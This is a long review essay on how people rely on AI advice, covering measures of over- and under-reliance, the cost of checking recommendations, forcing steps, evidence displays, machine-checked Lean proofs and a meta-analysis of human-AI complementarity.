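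The researchers randomly chose which decisions the AI gave no advice on, so its silence was unrelated to its confidence. This separates people's reaction to a selective adviser from the effect of any improvement in the advice. The researchers divided participants by self-rated financial skill and counted roughly the top 30% as experts.

| | Always advised | Sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: advice accepted | 38.2% | 53.3% |
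| Others: advice accepted | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts: mental burden, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Others: mental burden, from 1 to 5 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016), but the drop among the non-experts was not. The effect depended on how good people thought they were, but not detectably on how accurate they actually were before seeing advice.

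Sometimes withholding advice seems to have prevented a drop in experts' willingness to take it, rather than increasing that willingness. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session for those who always got advice, and went from 61% to 67% for those who sometimes got none. These comparisons rest on only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that silence worked by sparing experts the burden of weighing each recommendation against their own judgement. But in their analysis, lower burden accounts for a rise of only 2.3 percentage points in experts' acceptance, out of a total difference of 15.1 points in the table. Participants also rated their burden only after finishing, so those who agreed with the AI more may have remembered the task as easier.

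The comparison group may explain some of the rest. When one group got no recommendation, the other got a recommendation to switch to the second good answer, even if they had already chosen the first. Those experts may have tired of pointless corrections rather than of advice in general. The researchers found no sign that experts who faced more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with 115 experts in the study, they could have missed such an effect.

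A system that stayed silent when its confidence was low would tend to leave people without advice on the hardest cases, which random silence does not do. People who rate their own skill low would have the least to fall back on. A clear statement that the case is difficult and that they should ask a specialist might be more useful to them than no advice.

A system could also hold advice back when the person is busy. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarine crews, who have to watch for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The proposed system would estimate the crew's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, and show fewer minor alerts when the workload is high. But a crew is often busiest when an intrusion would do the most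 damage, so the system would estimate the risk of attack separately and show more alerts when that risk is high. It would also keep every hidden alert for later review. Nobody has yet tested whether the submarine's data can predict when a crew will start to miss things.

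## Why people accept wrong advice and what checking costs

The rate at which doctors override alerts doesn't show how many of the overrides were mistakes. To find out, researchers also need to know whether the advice was correct:

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

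### Measuring both errors

In most experiments on reliance, people answer a question, see an AI's advice and then answer again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this design. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two simple measures:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = switches to the advice ÷ decisions on which the person disagreed at first.

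The agreement fraction is high whenever the person and the AI reach the same answers on their own, even if the advice changed nothing. The switch fraction avoids this problem, but neither measure shows whether switching was a good idea.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that leave out cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer, because it's impossible to tell from those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

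relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

A single accuracy figure can't replace this pair. Suppose four people each disagree with an AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 50 of those cases and the person in the other 50.

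| What the person does | AI reliance | Self-reliance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| Never follows it | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50 on average |
| Usually spots which is right | 80% | 80% | 80 |

The first three people have the same accuracy, although one only over-relies, one only under-relies and one does both.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose 16 reviews, half of which the AI had misclassified. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted.

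| | Verdict only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Right at first, switched to wrong advice | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the difference in switches to right advice was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). The first group switched to right and wrong advice almost equally often, which suggests that they were reluctant to switch at all. Schemmer and colleagues instead take this group's self-reliance of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice, so someone who can't tell right advice from wrong scores 1. By this measure, the first group scores 1.05 and the second 1.27.

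None of these measures suits advice with no single right answer, such as a suggested essay. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) instead measured how closely 47 people's writing resembled an AI's suggestions. People who had seen a complete AI response wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. This shows that the AI influenced their writing, but not that it made the writing worse.

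### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

Judging reliance by results can be unfair to the person. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications that receive identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If results are the test, a lender who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and over-relied once, although nothing distinguished the two cases beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the lender could have expected the AI to do better than the lender's own judgement.

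Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. A person over-relies if this level is higher than an ideal decision-maker's would be with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. Their measure, based on expected results, distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it on the wrong occasions.

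Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 80% of the 50 questions that look routine and 40% of the 50 that look unusual. The person follows it on 40 routine questions and 30 unusual ones.

| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 |
| AI alone | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker, who follows the AI on the 50 routine questions | 70 |
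| Ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI 70 times | 66 |
| The actual person, who also follows it 70 times | 58 |

The most that a choice between the two answers can add to the better of them alone is 70 − 60 = 10 right answers. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of that amount:

reliance loss = (70 − 66) ÷ 10 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (66 − 58) ÷ 10 = 0.8.

This person accepts wrong advice 26 times and rejects right advice 16 times, but if they followed the AI half as often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, their score would fall from 58 to 49. The larger problem is choosing which advice to follow. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier researchers found the same contradiction in real experiments, where people did worse than the AI alone even though most of their errors came from accepting its mistakes.

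The measure requires a record of what people would have decided without the AI, and of how often the people and the AI are each right on each kind of case. An experimenter can collect this data, but a hospital or a bank usually can't.

### When a check is worth making

Choosing which advice to follow often means checking it, which takes time. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

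*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of an AI's recommendations are wrong, a check catches 60% of the errors, and each error costs £1,000. A check is then worth at most £30 (0.05 × 0.6 × £1,000), so an employee whose time costs £60 an hour should spend no more than half an hour on it.

If the AI improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the same check is worth £6, or six minutes. A sensible employee may therefore stop checking and accept every remaining error. The employer still loses less than before, because unchecked advice from the better AI loses £10 on average, while checked advice from the worse one lost £20 plus the cost of the check. But a researcher who measured over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations accepted would find that it had risen to 100%.

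The formula treats each recommendation separately, which works only if the employee has time to spare. Every 25-minute check of the worse AI's advice is worth doing on its own, but the employee can finish only 19 in an eight-hour day. If 100 recommendations arrive, checking one means skipping another, so *c* has to include the value of the skipped check.

Checking can also lead people to reject correct advice. If they reject 2% of correct recommendations and each rejection costs £1,000, the value of checking falls by 0.95 × 0.02 × £1,000 = £19, to £11.

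People also have to guess *p*, and a short track record is a poor guide. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 will all be right. Someone who starts with such a run could easily conclude that checking is pointless.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that accepting wrong advice is often a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and accept the advice if checking doesn't seem worthwhile. The researchers described this trade-off without a formula and tested their argument on 731 people.

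Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path to the exit, which went through a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted.

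| Change | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Larger maze (25 × 25 instead of 10 × 10), no path shown | Rose |
| Path highlighted on a 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 maze | No clear change |
| Path highlighted on a 50 × 50 maze | Fell |
| Path written out ("left, left, up") instead of highlighted | Rose, to about the level with no path |
| Path turned blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Fell |

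In the last experiment, people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for one with the path shown. The researchers adjusted the offer after each choice to find how many credits people would give up to see the path. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a 25 × 25 maze than in a 10 × 10 one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one, so they valued explanations more when the explanations saved more work.

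These results support most of the cost-benefit account. A highlighted path lowers *c*, a blue section also raises *d*, and a bonus raises *L*. The account also predicted that the highlighted path would help in 25 × 25 mazes, but it didn't. The result of zero comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong recommendations. None of the experiments varied *p*, so they don't test whether people check less as an AI becomes more reliable.

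The paths were also better than most real explanations, because every wrong recommendation came with a visible mistake.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. For example, a person who is shown a path through a maze can check it without solving the whole maze. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may help an engineer fix the AI, but it doesn't necessarily help someone decide whether that answer is right.

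They compare two explanations that consist of highlighted text. In one, the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights his birthplace in a passage from a trusted source. The reader can confirm the answer in seconds. In the other, the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a phrase about impressive special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read the whole review to find the error.

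Even a path through a maze lets people verify only some answers. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. If a path crosses a wall, that route fails, but another route may lead to the same exit.

Fok and Weld list 29 published results on whether explanations helped people and AI together do better than either alone. In five of the 29, the explanations let people verify the AI's answers, and people and AI did better together in all five. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and someone else might have classified some of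 them differently. One of the 24 is the experiment with New York flats, in which seeing a model's weights made its errors harder to notice.

Later experiments also found that explanations can make people follow advice without helping them judge it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations switched to right advice more often than those who saw feature-based ones. But they were worse at rejecting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations in words and 37.7% of the time with them, but the difference was not significant.

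Showing people evidence may reduce their reliance on AI more than giving them explanations does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while those who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to use the evidence.

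Some advice can't be verified before a person has to act on it. No explanation from an AI can prove that a defendant will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. A judge can only consider how often the AI has been right about similar people.

### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

The cost-benefit account assumes that people at least roughly weigh costs against benefits before they accept advice, but they may accept it out of habit. *Automation bias*, which Mosier and Skitka described in the 1990s, is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own attention. It can lead a pharmacist to supply the wrong drug because the software recommends it, or to miss a dangerous combination because no warning appears. Measures of over-reliance usually omit the second kind of error because there was no advice to accept.

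Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it *cognitive surrender* when a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and keeps control of the reasoning. They also see it as broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether.

They tested the idea with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random for each puzzle.

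In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77 out of 100, compared with 65), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

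The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles, and people opened it on 53% of them. Assuming it had no effect on the puzzles where they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where they opened it. So for every 80 wrong answers people took from the chatbot, they gave only about 27 fewer right answers.

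Following the chatbot could also have been reasonable. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so *L* was close to zero, and people who knew ChatGPT had little reason to expect it to fail half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their other two experiments offer more evidence on whether people weigh the effort of checking against the loss from a wrong answer.

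In the second, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. This should have made checking harder and led people to defer more, but they followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). The limit also left less time to consult the chatbot, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of harder checking.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. The cost-benefit account predicts this rise, since the money increases *L* and participants learn from the feedback that *p* is high. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more.

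Even so, people given pay and feedback followed 58% of the wrong answers. This is the study's best evidence for surrender, though each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles, which gave them few chances to learn how often it failed. In the first two experiments, people who said they trusted AI more also followed it more. This fits both accounts, because they may not have thought about the answers or may have had a lower estimate of *p*.

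On this evidence, people do respond to the benefits of checking and to the time and effort it takes, but many underestimate the risk at first and correct their estimate slowly. The two accounts lead to different remedies. People who have weighed the effort need an easier way to check, while people who never considered checking need a reason to stop and think.

### Rejecting right advice

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe over-reliance as the most frequent error in experiments with AI. Researchers have also looked for it more often than for under-reliance. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and eight reported a measure of under-reliance.

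In the hotel review experiment, people who saw only the AI's verdict kept their wrong answer about 70% of the time when the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues call this severe under-reliance. But the AI was right about only half of the reviews the researchers had chosen, which is no better than chance, so people lost nothing on average by ignoring it, and their caution was not a mistake by Fok and Weld's standard of expected performance.

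Stronger evidence comes from tasks in which the advice was better than people's own judgment, such as pricing ordinary New York flats with a model's help or playing blackjack with the correct advice on the screen. In both, people would have done better on average by following the advice more closely.

One likely cause is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake. A person who sees one error in 20 recommendations may reject the next 19, even if their own judgement is wrong more often.

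The time and effort needed to check advice can also lead people to under-rely on it. Someone who has no time to check has to accept or reject the advice as it stands, and will probably reject it if they feel sure of their own answer. Making advice easier to check could therefore reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is likely to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, because it doesn't help people identify which advice is wrong.

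## Interfaces that help people check advice

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check advice only when the check seems worth the effort. If so, a designer can make checking easier or make it harder to skip. Researchers have tried both, by changing what a person sees or the order in which it appears. Most of these designs make the user lose something, such as time or some of the good advice.

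### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a decision so that the person has to think about it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", in which a doctor pauses before settling on a diagnosis.

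Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three forcing steps with AI advice. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both choices and was right about the ingredient for 75% of the meals. The forcing steps were:

- The participant decides, then sees the AI's suggestion and can change the answer.
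- The participant sees the suggestion only after clicking a button to ask for it.
- The participant waits 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Some of the other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and the rest had no AI. The table shows how well the 199 people in the analysis picked out the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
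| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With a forcing step, people gave more than three times as many right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. The experiment found no detectable difference between the three steps, so it gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over having them wait half a minute.

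Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, which means that people with a forcing step must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 72% right without a forcing step

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 67% right with one.

A forcing step raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when the advice was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about one recommendation in five is wrong. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly four points. This is a rough estimate, because the five-point loss could be due to chance and people might behave differently with a better AI. But a forcing step is clearly less useful when the advice is usually right.

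Forcing steps reduced satisfaction less than suggested by some accounts, such as Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, which reports that participants disliked them. On a five-point scale, people's agreement that they would like to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with a forcing step and 3.78 without one, which is not a significant difference. They did find the system significantly more complex with a forcing step. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who did better when the AI was wrong trusted and liked the system less, but this may be because they had noticed its mistakes.

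### Evidence in place of a verdict

A designer can also leave out the AI's verdict instead of delaying it with a forcing step. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people each.

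The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It judged only 60.5% of them correctly, and people working alone did better.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
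| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. However, on sentences the AI had judged correctly, people were about seven points less accurate with this display than with the one that included the AI's reasoning and verdict. A verdict alone did no detectable harm, but people over-relied on a verdict shown with a confidence score.

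Quotations can remain useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues sorted the quoted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, so some of the "wrong" cases may have included good evidence. But choosing evidence is a kind of advice, so an assistant that picked only quotations supporting its own mistake could mislead people without stating a verdict.

The benefit of the evidence display is also less certain than it appears in the table. The display raised accuracy on the 280 sentences to 73.3%, a significant improvement over no assistance (*p* = 0.023). But the researchers tested nine displays against no assistance, and a simple correction for nine comparisons would require a *p*-value below 0.006.

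The benefit had disappeared by a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference (*p* = 0.65), and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate than no assistance (*p* = 0.004). People had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so the assistant's quotations saved them less work.

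### Splitting advice into parts

An AI that draws on several kinds of data can show the conclusion it reaches from each kind. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable. The researchers had asked GPT-5.1 to judge each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications, and once from both. Half of the participants saw only the judgment based on both, and half saw all three.

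The researchers expected a conflict between the photographs and the specifications to act as a warning. They chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed.

| | Combined verdict only | All three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Partial verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
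| Partial verdicts conflict: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Partial verdicts conflict: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People took agreement as confirmation but did not act on conflict. Showing the parts made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, their overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

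Trusting agreement would have made sense if the partial verdicts had been independent. Suppose two independent advisers are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Both are right in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of cases and both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. If one copies the other, they always agree but are right only 75% of the time. Both verdicts on the cars came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The screen didn't show people how often matching verdicts were right, and they got no feedback from which to learn it.

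Splitting advice into parts is more useful when the person can check each part. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which an AI divided a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made it easier for them to verify the results and steer the analysis. An analyst can check an assumption such as "leave out customers who joined this year" without redoing the analysis. A car buyer who learns that the AI rated the photographs highly can only accept or reject that rating.

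### Arguments for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that an AI should rule out unlikely options and give evidence for and against whichever of the others the person wants to consider, instead of recommending a single answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a suspicious patch of skin. The AI might list melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, with the signs that support and contradict each, and the doctor would make the diagnosis.

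The display needs a way to measure how strongly a fact counts for an option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the *weight of evidence*:

weight = log (share of cases with the fact if the option is true ÷ share with the fact if it is false).

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 15% of other houses. The ratio of these percentages is 4, so being very well built is evidence that a house is expensive. If expensive, medium and cheap houses are equally common, the odds that a house is expensive start at 1 to 2. Learning that the house is very well built multiplies those odds by 4, giving 2 to 1, which raises the probability from 33% to 67%.

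In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked people to judge from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for and against it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw only the evidence for and against each of the three prices. The third group made the most accurate decisions. It over-relied on the AI less than the first group did, but was slightly more likely to decide wrongly when the AI was right.

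Kornowicz (2024) did not find the same benefit in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Participants received 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some had no AI, and others saw the AI's estimate, its evidence or both. The group that tested Tim Miller's design had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against. Their estimates were not significantly better, and people used the evidence only superficially.

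The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz hid it behind buttons and gave participants more than three times as many facts to weigh. The AI in the income experiment was a logistic regression, so participants had to add up 20 weighted facts to get an estimate from its evidence. Many of Slack and colleagues' participants struggled with this kind of calculation even with a worksheet. When an AI presents both sides but leaves out the total, people have to do the hardest step themselves.

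The fact-checking experiment tested another version of the idea, in which people saw two AI outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts. They did no better than they did alone, even when one of the outputs repeated the AI's correct verdict. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored both outputs.

### Chat against charts

A person can also check advice by looking at the data behind it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with 134 managers, most of them in manufacturing. Each manager used either a dashboard of charts and filters or a chatbot based on GPT-4o to examine the same simulated factory data. The easiest of the three tasks was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the harder two required combining more pieces of information.

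| Task | Average score, chat | Average score, charts | Seconds, chat | Seconds, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the easy task. On the harder tasks the dashboard looked faster, but the differences could be due to chance. The chatbot's lead in accuracy was significantly smaller on the hard task than on the easy one.

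Managers reported less mental effort with the chatbot on all three tasks, although the difference on the hard task was less than half that on the easy one. On the hard task, both groups lost about half the marks, and the chatbot's users did no better even though they found the work easier. A designer who compared the two interfaces by reported effort would choose the chatbot for every task.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that charts help with harder tasks because they show many figures at once. A chat gives information one reply at a time, so users have to remember earlier replies or scroll back, and can't easily see what a reply has left out. The managers seemed aware of these limits. They were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, but were more willing to act on it after checking it with another tool.

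Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice could explain some of the change. Dashboard users may have needed the easy task to learn where everything was. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might answer the hard question correctly. Users would then score better but would still need a way to confirm the answer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a person can leave most of the checking to a machine. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already accepted. It checks every step the same way, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is.

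AI now produces proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need almost 14 years to read them all.

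About 45% of the papers, roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. A reader can let the computer check these proofs and needs to confirm only that each formal statement matches the paper's claim. For the other 400 or so, somebody still has to read the argument or translate it into code.

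The reader needs to check carefully that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. If someone left out the word "positive" when writing the theorem in Lean, an AI could disprove it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker would correctly accept the disproof, but it would not apply to the real theorem. The reader needs to check the definitions too, because a statement can look right but use a word that the author has defined wrongly. An author can also add extra assumptions, so the reader should have Lean list everything the proof relies on.

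A person may therefore be able to check a proof of several hundred pages by reading a page-long statement. That is a far larger gain than any of the displays above achieved, but it does not make the proof easier to understand. A proof, like Thompson's endgame table, can be correct without giving people any useful ideas.

Business strategy has no equivalent, because whether a plan will work doesn't follow from definitions and axioms. Suppose an AI advises a café to open two hours earlier. If 30 extra customers each bring in £4 after the cost of their food and drink, and the extra wages are £90, a computer can prove that opening early is profitable, because 30 × £4 is £120. It can't prove that 30 extra customers will come, which is what the owner needs to know. Opening early for a month would provide some evidence, but that is slow, and the weather or a rival's closure could also bring in extra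 customers.

Software can check some parts of a plan automatically, such as whether the costs fit the budget or the staff rota covers every shift. These checks catch careless mistakes and leave the person more time to examine the assumptions, which are usually the main source of doubt.

### Repeated tests, and who benefits

Forcing steps have had the most follow-up tests, with mixed results. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing steps may have made automation bias worse. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder version on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Participants saw only part of the explanation for the AI's suggestion and had to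 work out the rest. This reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* reports that the full explanation worked better. Hiding part of an explanation just adds work if the full one makes the answer easy to verify.

No other design here has a clear independent replication. The successful test of for-and-against evidence came from a team that included Tim Miller, and the separate test by Kornowicz found no benefit. The evidence display helped at first, but not in a later round by the same researchers. The car and factory results each come from a single experiment. Machine-checked proofs don't depend on replication in the same way, because anyone can run the checker again.

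Some designs also help certain users more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing steps helped people more if they had a high *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys demanding mental work, though the size of the gap depended on the question. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in the high group, while the low group's change, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work which found that an explanation without a recommendation also helps people with a high need for cognition more.

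The chatbot in the factory experiment may have had the opposite bias. Managers who rated their data skills lowest scored 12 points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while the others scored about the same with either. The planned comparison between managers with the lowest and highest self-ratings was not significant, so the pattern needs another test.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may be a greater disadvantage for experts. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who had already made their own decision were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine and law may tolerate the extra step, but that people using consumer products typically abandon systems that make them think harder. One response is to adapt the design to the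 user. Buçinca's group at Harvard has built a system that uses questions to estimate how much a person will rely on the AI, then intervenes more when the estimate is high.

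## Whether people and AI together outperform either alone

Most trials of a new display compare people who have it with people who don't. Someone deciding how to use an AI also needs to know how well the AI performs alone. *Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Beating only the unaided person is much easier, because people can do that by copying an AI that is better at the task than they are.

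Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. A person gets 80 right, including 6 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 74 | 16 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 4 |

If the person sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions, then

joint score = AI's right answers + AI's errors corrected − AI's right answers overturned.

A person who corrects 3 of the AI's errors but overturns 5 of its right answers scores 90 + 3 − 5 = 88. That is eight more than the person would score alone, so a study that left out the AI's own score would report a success, even though the AI alone would have scored two more. The highest score they could reach together is 96, because neither has the right answer on the other four cases. To reach it, the person would have to pick the right answer every time only one of them had it.

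### The 2024 meta-analysis and its 2026 update

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

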